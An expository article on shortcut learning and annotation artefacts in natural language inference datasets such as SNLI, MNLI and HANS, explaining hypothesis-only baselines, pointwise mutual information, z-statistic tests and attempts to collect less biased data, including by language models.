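# Robustness Bias in Natural Language Inference: How Datasets and Models Favour Shortcuts

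## The inference task, its benchmarks and the meaning of robustness

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The corresponding labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. If the premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field," then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick. These examples come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to the people who wrote the dataset presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015).

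Researchers took up the task to test whether a program captures what sentences mean. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that capturing meaning is the only hard machine-learning problem a system must solve to do well at it. That argument holds only if a system needs the meaning to find the right label. If the wording of the hypothesis reveals the label, a system can use that wording to score highly on both the task and tests of robustness.

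### What counts as entailment

Entailment in NLI is looser than logical consequence. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, who set out an early form of the task in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), counted a hypothesis as true if people would typically infer it from the text, given common background knowledge. One of their texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. Strictly, he could have been wounded that May and died in 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as true because the guidelines accepted inferences that are very probable, even if not certain.

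In *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), Korman, Mack and colleagues found that definitions of entailment based on logic exclude inferences that readers make and allow inferences that they don't. From "There are Algerians in Paris" a reader infers that there are Algerians in France, although logic alone does not establish that Paris is in France. From the news that most passengers survived a crash, a reader infers that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. Logic also allows inferences that no ordinary reader makes, since a contradiction implies every sentence and a set of axioms implies theorems that mathematicians struggled to prove. Korman and colleagues proposed defining entailment by what a reader would be *justified* in inferring, rather than what a reader *would* infer. The benchmarks still use what a reader would infer, which *Stress-Testing the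 Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls "entailment by democracy".

For the test data of the two largest datasets described below, five people label each pair and the majority label is taken as correct. Bowman and colleagues found a majority for 98 per cent of the pairs they checked in this way, but all five labels agreed for only 58 per cent. Agreement was lowest on the neutral label, with a Fleiss's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.60, against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. Individual annotators matched the majority label 89 per cent of the time, which slightly overstates agreement because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. Some of the answers counted as model errors are therefore on pairs that people also label differently.

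Contradiction also depends on a convention. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues dealt with most such cases by having both sentences describe the same photograph.

### Four datasets and two kinds of model

Four datasets recur in the research on shortcuts.

- **SNLI**, the Stanford NLI corpus of Bowman and colleagues, has about 570,000 pairs. The premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis to order for each label.
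- **MultiNLI**, or **MNLI**, is the corpus of Williams and colleagues, who collected 433,000 pairs in much the same way from ten genres of written and spoken English. Five of the genres appear in the training data, so that one test set (the "matched" one) covers familiar genres and another (the "mismatched" one) covers new ones.
- **Adversarial NLI**, or **ANLI**, comes from Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, who paid people to write hypotheses that a strong model of the day would mislabel. They did this in three rounds, with a stronger model each time, and put into the test sets only those errors on which other people had confirmed the right label.
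- **HANS**, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, consists of 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. It is a challenge set: on half of the pairs, a shallow rule that the makers suspected models of using gives the wrong answer.

Random guessing scores 33.3 per cent with three labels and 50 per cent with two. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because McCoy and colleagues often could not tell neutral from contradiction in their own sentences. Merging labels can raise the baseline substantially. The most frequent of SNLI's three labels covers 34.3 per cent of the test set, but if neutral and contradiction are merged, a program that always answers "non-entailment" scores 66 per cent. On HANS the same program scores only 50 per cent, because the two classes are equal in size. A model can also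 score below chance, and a score far below it means the model is following a rule that usually gives the wrong answer. The model used as the target in the first round of ANLI scores zero on that round's test set, by construction.

Most of the older results concern fine-tuned encoders. An encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa first learns general regularities of language from a large body of unlabelled text. Researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled NLI pairs, so that it takes a premise and hypothesis together and assigns a probability to each label. McCoy and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, took its most probable label for each HANS pair, and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Because such a model is trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs from the benchmark's own writers, it can easily learn their habits.

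A prompted large language model receives the task as text and answers in text, with no further training on labelled pairs. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces several of these prompts. The simplest asks for the inference relationship between two sentences and allows the answers "entailment" and "other". A longer version adds two solved examples, one of which pairs "My heart is broken" with "I am happy" and gives the answer "other". These prompts reduce the task from three labels to two, so scores obtained with them cannot be compared with three-label scores without checking the baseline.

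### Cues, annotation artefacts and shortcuts

A cue is a surface feature of the input that helps predict the label but does not determine it. The usual example is the word "not" in the hypothesis, which, as McCoy and colleagues note, is common in contradictions in standard training sets. Yet "The dogs are not indoors" follows from the caption about the field. Another cue is word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" both contain every word of the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but only the first entails it.

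Annotation artefacts are cues that enter a dataset through the way people wrote or collected it. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey by Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), traces the term to a 2018 paper by Gururangan and colleagues. Such a cue can depend so much on its dataset that a rule learned from one dataset would mislead on another, as word overlap shows. In MNLI, pairs with complete overlap are mostly entailments. The organisers of the 2005 challenge told their annotators to avoid a simple link between overlap and entailment, and later found that most pairs with very high overlap were non-entailments.

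A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that uses a cue in place of the inference. For example, if hypotheses containing *not* tend to be contradictions in a dataset, a model may learn to answer *contradiction* whenever the hypothesis contains *not*. Showing that the cue exists and showing that the model uses it require different evidence. To find cues, researchers train a classifier on the hypotheses alone and check whether it beats chance. If it does, the hypotheses carry information about the labels, but a model that sees both sentences may not be using that information. To find a shortcut, researchers have to test the model itself on pairs where the cue no longer predicts the label. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a hypothesis-only score near chance does not rule out cues, because partial input may not reveal all of them. Word overlap between the premise and hypothesis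 could be one such cue, since it cannot be computed from the hypothesis alone.

### Three things called robustness

Robustness broadly means how well a model keeps giving correct answers when the input or its distribution changes. Papers on NLI use the word for at least three measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Schlegel and colleagues call a model robust if it does about as well on data from a changed distribution as on the original test set. The result depends heavily on what has changed. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a recurrent network that was among the best NLI models in 2017, on MNLI. It scored 72.3 per cent on familiar genres and 72.1 per cent on new ones, which looks like near-perfect robustness. But the same model scored 60.7 per cent on SNLI, where ESIM trained on SNLI reached 86.7. MNLI's new genres changed the source of the premises, but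 the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses under nearly identical instructions, so any habits they had would have carried over into the new test. This may partly explain the tiny gap, though the figures alone cannot establish it. For current systems, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that both fine-tuned and prompted models perform reasonably well within a domain but fall significantly short of human performance across domains, though it relies partly on experiments with BERT from 2019 and 2021.

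*Invariance* means that a model's answer stays the same when the meaning does. A tester paraphrases a sentence, or makes some other change that doesn't affect the correct label, and counts how often the model's answer is unchanged.

*Sensitivity* means that a model changes its answer when a change in meaning alters the correct label.

A model that ignores the premise is perfectly invariant to changes in it but has no sensitivity to them, because no such change can alter its answer. Suppose such a model answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is "A neighbour bought Maria's bicycle". This is correct for the premise "Maria sold her bicycle to a neighbour", and remains correct if the premise is reworded as "Maria sold a neighbour her bicycle". If the premise is instead "Maria refused to sell her bicycle to anyone", the correct label is contradiction, but the model still answers "entailment".

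Real models have shown a milder form of this behaviour. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel, 2018) tested ESIM and two other pre-BERT networks on SNLI training pairs after swapping a word in the premise with a related word in the hypothesis. When the words were opposites, such as "sunset" and "sunrise", the pair remained a contradiction, and ESIM's accuracy fell only from 97.0 to 93.3 per cent. Swapping a general word with a specific one can change the label. Siblings on a footbridge are on a bridge, but siblings on a bridge need not be on a footbridge, so entailment becomes neutral. On the pairs whose label changed in such swaps, ESIM scored 31.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

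The authors also replaced one word in a pair of opposites with a near-synonym of the other, which changed the correct label for about half of the contradictions. ESIM made 131 errors on those changed pairs, and in 100 of them it repeated the label it had given before the replacement. Repeating labels had helped its score in the sunset-and-sunrise test, where the old label was still correct.

### Robustness bias

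Work on NLI has no settled definition of "robustness bias". In fairness research, the phrase has a different, formal meaning. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) uses it for cases where some groups are easier to attack than others. The measure is based on each input's distance from the decision boundary, the line at which the classifier's output flips. For a given distance, a group's robustness bias is the absolute difference between the share of its correctly classified members that lie further away than that and the same share among everyone else. In one example, a small alteration to a face image changed the predicted age group for a Black woman, while an alteration of equal size did not change the prediction for a white man. A classifier can be fully accurate on every group and still have this bias.

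A working definition of robustness bias in NLI is the error in a measured robustness score that arises because cues in the test favour or oppose the right label. Suppose a model draws the correct inference on 60 of every 100 pairs and relies on a shortcut for the other 40. If the cue points to the right label in 36 of those 40, the model scores 96 per cent. If the cue is right only a third of the time, as a random guess would be, the score is about 73. On a challenge set where the cue always points to a wrong label, it is 60. With the middle score as the reference, the first overstates the model's robustness by 23 points and the last understates it by 13. One could argue for 60 as the reference instead, since the model infers nothing on the remaining pairs. That would change the size of each error but not the 36-point gap between the first and last scores.

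In Sanchez Carmona and colleagues' test with swapped opposites, a shortcut usually gives the right answer. The correct label was always contradiction, and 89 per cent of the pairs contained two words that had occurred together mostly in contradictions during training. A program that only looked up the usual label of the two words would therefore have scored 89 per cent. One of the networks tested, an attention-based model that ignores word order, scored 94.6 per cent. Its accuracy was about 98.5 per cent when the usual label of the word pair was contradiction, 80.7 per cent when it was neutral, and 50 per cent when the two words had never occurred in that order in training. The last two groups are small, with 26 and 40 pairs, but accuracy was clearly lower in both.

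The problem persists with newer models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models alongside fine-tuned encoders on damaged inputs, such as sentences with all the nouns removed or the words shuffled. They conclude that robustness to such damage on familiar NLI benchmarks reflects the benchmark more than the model.

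## How writing sentences to order leaves cues to the label

In SNLI and MNLI, workers started from a label, such as contradiction, and wrote a sentence to fit it. People who write many contradictions settle into habitual ways of producing them. Anything they do more often for one label than for the others becomes a cue that a reader, who starts from the sentence, can use to infer the label.

### One premise, three requests

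Bowman and colleagues collected SNLI on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions, one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. *Lost in Inference* (2024) notes that the procedure for MNLI was similar.

Under this design, every premise has one hypothesis for each label, so a classifier can't predict the label better than chance from the premise alone. Any cue must be in the hypothesis or in how the two sentences match.

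Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that workers adopted rules of thumb to write hypotheses quickly. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one adds that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of them.

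Workers can quickly contradict a caption by denying part of it, and *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* are all strong signs of contradiction. They can also describe something incompatible with the scene. Most captions describe an activity, so a worker can contradict nearly any of them by writing that the person is asleep. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists ten common words closely tied to contradiction in SNLI, including *sleeping*, *asleep*, *sleeps*, *nobody*, *no*, *alone* and *empty*. *Cat* is also on the list, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

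A neutral hypothesis must be plausible but left open by the premise, and the easy way to write one is to add a detail. Workers added adjectives such as *tall* and *sad*, superlatives such as *first* and *favorite*, and reasons introduced by *because*. These additions also make sentences longer. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), and half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral.

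Workers could safely write an entailed hypothesis by saying less than the premise. They replaced dogs with *animals*, guitars with *instruments*, beaches with *outdoors*, and exact numbers with *some* or *at least*. They also seem to have simply deleted words from the premise, since 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses in SNLI contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. These habits make word overlap and short length cues to the label. Sixty per cent of entailments have seven tokens or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues found similar trends in MNLI, though length was a weaker cue there.

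Some of these habits may come from the instructions. In their example about the dogs in the field, the entailed sentence mentions animals outdoors, and *animal* and *outdoors* are among the five words most associated with entailment in SNLI. The neutral sentence has a purpose clause, "to catch a stick", and such clauses are typical of SNLI's neutral hypotheses.

The five words that most strongly indicate contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2 per cent of contradictions, and the five in MNLI in at most 7.6 per cent. So a classifier that uses only the hypothesis has to combine many cues to do well across a whole test set.

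### Measuring how much a word gives away

To find these words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Suppose a dataset has 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label, and the word *never* appears in 12 of them, 10 of which are contradictions. Then p(word, label) is 10/300, p(word) is 12/300 and p(label) is 1/3. If the word were unrelated to the label, we would expect 4 of the 12 to be contradictions. The ratio of p(word, label) to p(word) × p(label) is therefore 10/4, or 2.5, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 0.92. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the word appears with that label less often than expected by chance.

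| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI with contradiction | PMI after adding 5 to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| dog | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| zebra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.12 |

Raw PMI can overrate rare words. The invented example *zebra* occurs once, in a contradiction, so it gets the highest PMI possible with three equally common labels, although a rule based on it would help with only one pair. Adding a constant to every count before calculating PMI corrects this. With 5 added, *never* has 15 contradictions out of 27 and *zebra* has 6 out of 16, so *never* ranks higher. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 because their datasets are far larger.

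Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that come with a given label. When the labels are equally common, this ranks words in the same order as unsmoothed PMI. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) analysed a sample of 8,500 MNLI pairs and found that 407 of the 461 occurrences of *no*, or 88%, were in contradictions.

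### Scores without the premise

PMI examines one word at a time. A hypothesis-only classifier measures how far all the cues in the hypothesis go together.

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0 per cent of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most frequent label would score 34.3. On MNLI it scored 53.9 per cent on the matched set and 52.3 on the mismatched set, against baselines of 35.4 and 35.2. The score hardly dropped on the mismatched set, so the workers' habits carried over to new kinds of premise. RoBERTa, a stronger classifier, reached 62.0 per cent when Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues trained it on MNLI's hypotheses alone.

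Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. They used the InferSent model's recurrent network, which reads the hypothesis in both directions. The scores below are from the test sets, except those for MNLI, which are from its development sets.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Labels | Hypothesis only (%) | Most frequent label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to order | 3 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
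| MNLI matched | Workers wrote them to order | 3 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| MNLI mismatched | Workers wrote them to order | 3 | 55.2 | 35.2 |
| SICK | Rules altered existing captions | 3 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 3 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 3 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 2 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| ADD-1 | An adjective added to or removed from the premise | 2 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
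| SPR | Templates filled from linguistic annotations | 2 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | One word of the premise replaced | 2 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | A pronoun replaced by a possible referent | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets, with by far the largest gain on SNLI, which workers wrote to order. But Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction, and the gain on SPR, which was built from templates, is about as large as on MNLI. Many SPR hypotheses state that something was sentient, which is usually true of experts and false of campaigns. A classifier can learn this from the hypotheses, but it is knowledge about the world rather than a result of writers' habits.

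A dataset can contain cues to the label even when nobody wrote its sentences to order. In FN+, automatically replacing a word sometimes produced nonsense, such as "That is the way the system creations", and nonsense tended to carry the label "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues read samples of 50 hypotheses and found that 88 per cent of those the classifier had correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with 20 per cent of those it had correctly called not entailed.

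SICK is more similar to SNLI, and *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) compares the two. Both describe everyday scenes and draw on the same collection of captions, and only 0.15 per cent of the words in SICK's test pairs are missing from SNLI's training data. The main difference is that people wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while hand-crafted rules produced SICK's sentences. Tsuchiya found that SNLI's labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone and attributed much of neural models' high accuracy on SNLI to this. On SICK, Poliak and colleagues' classifier did not improve on the baseline.

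That contrast suggests that SNLI's cues come from writing sentences to order, but it probably overstates how free of cues SICK is. SICK has about 10,000 pairs to SNLI's 550,000, which gives a neural network much less to learn from. Gururangan and colleagues also cite Lai and Hockenmaier, who found in 2014 that negation and word overlap are highly predictive of SICK's labels.

### Individual writers or a shared request

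If the cues came from the quirks of a few prolific workers, keeping those workers' sentences out of the test set could remove the cues. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, had the identities of the 380 people behind about 400,000 MNLI pairs and tested this in three ways.

They first gave BERT the writer's identity along with each premise and hypothesis. Its accuracy on MNLI rose from 82.9 to 84.5 per cent, so knowing who wrote a sentence helps a little in predicting its label. Then they trained BERT to recognise the five most productive writers from their sentences. It did poorly on MNLI, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) below 0.5. On CommonsenseQA, a question-answering dataset written by fewer people, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91.

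In the last test, Geva and colleagues trained the model on examples from everyone except one prolific writer, or except a group of five less productive ones, and tested it on examples from the people left out. Compared with random splits of the same size, the change in MNLI accuracy ranged from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 4.6. Some writers may produce harder examples, so for the prolific writers the researchers moved up to 30 per cent of the held-out examples into the training data. If an unfamiliar style had been lowering accuracy, this should have helped. It raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points on two question-answering datasets but made almost no difference on MNLI. The researchers concluded that the variation on MNLI came mostly from how difficult each person's pairs were.

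Individual style therefore explains few of the cues that a hypothesis-only classifier uses in MNLI. The cues more likely come from habits that most of MNLI's writers share, and a test set written by new people under the same instructions would also contain those habits.

The baseline in the 2020 trials by Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues comes close to such an experiment. They repeated the MNLI protocol with 19 professional annotators and premises from Wikipedia, and collected 8,500 training pairs. The new labels were about as easy to guess as MNLI's. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the hypotheses alone scored 57.9 per cent on the new data, against 56.8 per cent for an MNLI sample of the same size.

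These annotators also received regular feedback, including warnings against patterns such as making entailments shorter than contradictions. Average hypothesis lengths were almost equal, at 10.6 words for entailment, 10.5 for neutral and 10.2 for contradiction. In the MNLI sample, neutral hypotheses were on average more than a word longer than the rest. Despite the feedback, the annotators still tended to use negation in contradictions, but they used *never* more often and *no* much less. *Never* occurred 255 times, 231 of them in contradictions, compared with 90 times in the MNLI sample.

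The choice of writers can still affect the cues. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, has one test set written by lay people and another written by experts under a protocol meant to reduce artefacts. The three words most associated with a label are all negations in the lay data, whereas only one of the top three is a negation in the expert data. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached about 60 per cent on the lay test set and did worse on the expert one. However, they were trained only on lay sentences, so the expert sentences may contain different cues that the classifiers could not have learned.

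### Trials of other protocols

Since the request itself invites the cues, an obvious remedy is to change the request. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues tried four changes, collecting 8,500 training pairs with each:

- Annotators read a whole paragraph as the premise.
- The text boxes already contained a copy of the premise, which annotators edited to fit each label.
- The text boxes contained a different but similar sentence to edit.
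- Annotators saw two similar premises and wrote one sentence that was true only of the first and another that was false only of the first. This version had no neutral label.

All four methods weakened the link between single words and labels. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 57.9 per cent in the baseline to 48.3 with paragraphs, 45.1 with a similar sentence to edit, and 40.4 with the premise to edit, which is only a few points above chance. Models given both sentences reached 82.9 per cent accuracy on the premise-editing data, close to the baseline's 84.8, so careless labelling cannot explain the fall.

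The changes nevertheless failed at their main purpose, producing better training data for other tasks. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on each NLI dataset and then on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a general test of language understanding. The average score was 67.3 without any NLI data, 72.2 with the baseline data, and between 69.2 and 70.3 with data from the four new protocols. A second model, XLNet, gave the same ranking with smaller gaps. They concluded that open-ended writing draws out creativity useful for training, and that the artefacts are a tolerable side effect. They thought the new protocols might still help in building evaluation data, which is the use that matters for measuring robustness.

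Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, used two methods that required workers only to label sentence pairs, not write them. One searched news text or Wikipedia for pairs of similar sentences. The other took matched sentences from Wikipedia in two languages and translated the non-English one into English. Labelling is cheaper than writing, so the same budget paid for about twice as many pairs.

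Pairing sentences automatically removed the negation cue from the news data but introduced a stronger overlap cue. In the baseline news data, which followed the MNLI protocol, the words most associated with contradiction were *never*, *no* and *any*. In the automatically paired data, they included *points* and *we*, and their PMI was lower. Vania and colleagues measured overlap as the number of distinct words that two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In the baseline news data, it averaged 23.5 per cent for entailments and about 18 per cent for the other labels. With automatic pairing, it averaged 46.6 per cent for entailments and 22 to 23 per cent for the others. Two independently written sentences seldom entail each other unless they are nearly identical. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect this cue, and Vania and colleagues warn that their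 low hypothesis-only scores mean little because the training sets were so small.

They too report a negative result overall. Averaged over nine NLI test sets, RoBERTa scored 56.6 per cent after training on written news pairs and 52.8 after training on automatically paired ones. Translated pairs did worst, at 48.7. Other results weaken the case against automatic pairing. On Wikipedia text, written and automatically paired data scored about the same, at 53.6 and 53.8 per cent. On tasks outside NLI, the new data clearly hurt RoBERTa but helped BERT about as much as the written data did.

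Labels can also come from an existing answer key. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) turned questions and their answers into hypotheses, so that correct answers gave entailments and wrong ones gave non-entailments. In the data they analysed, which came from questions about films, negation no longer marked the non-entailments, and length had little or no relation to the label.

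### When language models write the hypotheses

Language models can now write such sentences more cheaply than people can. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's original instructions to four models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama-2 70b, Mistral 7b and PaLM 2) to see whether they leave the same cues. Each model wrote three hypotheses per premise for a third of SNLI's training premises and all its development premises, producing 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs.

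Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand. They agreed with 94.3 per cent of GPT-4's labels, 89.7 per cent of Llama's and 83.7 per cent of Mistral's, compared with 92.7 per cent of SNLI's. They agreed with only 77.0 per cent of PaLM 2's labels and dropped that model. The models did worst on entailments, and the researchers accepted only 70 per cent of Mistral's.

They then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone, once for each dataset, and tested every classifier on every dataset.

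| Trained on | Tested on SNLI (%) | Llama-2 (%) | Mistral (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

When training and test sentences came from the same model, accuracy was between 86 and 96 per cent, compared with 72 per cent when people wrote the sentences. Naive Bayes, a simpler classifier that only counts words, scored 80 to 92 per cent on the models' sentences and 64 per cent on SNLI.

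The models use much the same tricks as the crowd workers but vary them less. Their entailments are full of *person* and *outdoors*, and their neutral sentences add friendships and intentions. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a longer paper on the same data, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) report that a Naive Bayes classifier using only ten words exceeds 60 per cent accuracy on each model's sentences. With ten words from SNLI, the same kind of classifier barely beats the baseline. *Swimming* occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, 92 per cent of them in contradictions. GPT-4 wrote about 44,500 contradictions, so roughly one in three mentions swimming.

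As the top row of the table shows, BERT trained on SNLI's human-written sentences scored 88 per cent on GPT-4's sentences but only 72 per cent on SNLI's own. Naive Bayes scored 82 and 64 per cent. GPT-4 seems to use the human cues more consistently than people do. *Sleeping*, for instance, occurs 1,747 times in the human-written hypotheses for these premises and marks a contradiction 84 per cent of the time. In GPT-4's hypotheses it occurs 2,326 times and marks a contradiction 91 per cent of the time. Cleaner labels can't account for a gap in scores this large, because the hand check found GPT-4's labels less than two points better than SNLI's. The result does not extend to every model, since the same BERT classifier did slightly worse on Llama's sentences than on SNLI's, and clearly worse on Mistral's.

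Proebsting and Poliak also checked whether the models had memorised SNLI from their training data. On average, a model's hypothesis and the human one for the same premise and label shared only about a fifth of their words. After reading thousands of examples, they judged that the models were not paraphrasing SNLI either. They had hoped to check directly by including models with public training data, but those models could not write accurate entailments.

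Some of the cues come from the prompt. Its sample contradiction opens with *The* and puts the pets on a couch. Mistral used *couch* 2,330 times, 91 per cent of the time in contradictions, and about seven in ten of its contradictions contain a capitalised *The*. The crowd workers had read the same example, and *couch* is a contradiction cue in their sentences too, though they used it only 477 times for the same premises. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the models' prompt gave the example twice, the second time to show the output format. A different prompt might weaken these cues, and newer models might write with more variety, but neither paper tests this.

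The 2025 paper also used PMI to look for social stereotypes. In both the human-written and machine-written sentences, words for men were associated with violence, work and physical activity.

Hiring people to write sentences is no longer a sure way to avoid the patterns in language models' writing. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33 to 46 per cent of the crowd workers on one summarisation task had probably used a language model to do it.

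## Which correlations count as spurious

In SNLI, the words *no* and *cat* both correlate with the contradiction label. Researchers call such correlations spurious, but they disagree about why. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or from a third factor that influences both variables. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 65 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that very few used this definition. In the others, researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it held in new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it could harm anyone.

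These standards conflict for the word *not*. The word is clearly relevant to whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, and people use it. But a rule that equates *not* with contradiction will fail on data whose writers used negation differently. The choice of standard affects how we measure robustness, because we can fault a model for relying on a word only if it should have ignored that word.

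### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed the strictest standard in *Competency Problems*. They argued that in a task meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if all labels are equally common among the inputs that contain any given word. In NLI, a third of the pairs containing *not* should be entailments, a third neutral and a third contradictions. The name comes from the linguists' term for a speaker's ability to understand essentially any well-formed sentence.

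Gardner and colleagues use film reviews as their main example. Reviews containing "amazing" are mostly positive, but a competent reader knows the word can be negated or sarcastic, and so reads the rest of the sentence. A model that relies on "amazing" alone has learned how often reviewers use the word sincerely, but little about how words combine. Gardner and colleagues accept that this shortcut is useful for just sorting reviews, but object to it when the goal is to find out whether a machine understands them.

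To explain how real datasets depart from this standard, they model the writing of data as rejection sampling. Imagine a writer who draws finished examples from a pool in which no single word predicts the label. Whenever a certain word turns up with the "wrong" label, the writer discards the example with probability *r* and draws again. Suppose there are only two labels, contradiction and non-contradiction, and the writer draws 200 examples containing *never*, half with each label. With *r* at 0.5, the writer keeps all 100 contradictions and about 50 of the others, so two-thirds of the remaining examples with *never* are contradictions. In general:

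share of the favoured label = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is a half when the writer discards nothing and rises to 1 when the writer discards every example with the wrong label. Gardner and colleagues use this model because it approximates the result of many kinds of bias and is easy to analyse, but they do not claim that people write this way.

The formula does not include dataset size, so collecting ten times as many examples does not change the expected share if the writers keep the same habits. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, because the biases partly cancel out, but not if their habits are the same. Geva and colleagues' results suggest that MNLI's writers mostly shared the same habits.

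### The z-statistic

Gardner and colleagues test each word with a standard statistic:

z = (p − p0) / sqrt( p0 × (1 − p0) / n )

Here *p* is the share of the word's occurrences that have a given label, *p0* is the share expected if the word were uninformative, and *n* is the number of occurrences. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so *z* expresses the actual deviation as a multiple of that size.

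Suppose a word occurs in 900 hypotheses, 400 of them contradictions. Then *p* is 0.444, *p0* is 0.333, and the denominator is the square root of 0.222/900, or 0.0157. Dividing the difference between *p* and *p0*, 0.111, by 0.0157 gives a *z* of about 7.1. If the word occurs in only 90 hypotheses, 40 of them contradictions, the share is the same but the denominator grows to 0.0497, and *z* falls to about 2.2. Pointwise mutual information without smoothing is 0.29 in both cases, because it depends only on the share.

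SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some will have a high *z* by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level (here 0.01) by the number of tests. The resulting threshold is a *z* of about 5. The word with 900 occurrences easily exceeds it, unlike the word with 90.

The more often a word occurs, the smaller the imbalance it needs to pass:

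| Occurrences of the word | Share with one label needed to pass (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56.7 |
| 1,000 | 40.7 |
| 10,000 | 35.7 |
| 100,000 | 34.1 |

A larger dataset will therefore have more words that pass, even if its writers are no more biased. Gardner and colleagues saw this in SNLI, where far fewer words passed in a random sample about a quarter of the size. In the full dataset, the words with the highest *z* for the neutral label are *for* and *to*, common words with a slight imbalance. The number of words that pass is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes, because a small dataset can seem unbiased merely because the test has little power.

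A word can also have a high *z* and still be a weak cue. If a word occurs 10,000 times and 36 per cent of those occurrences are in neutral pairs, it passes the test, but a program that always answered "neutral" for pairs containing the word would beat guessing by less than three percentage points.

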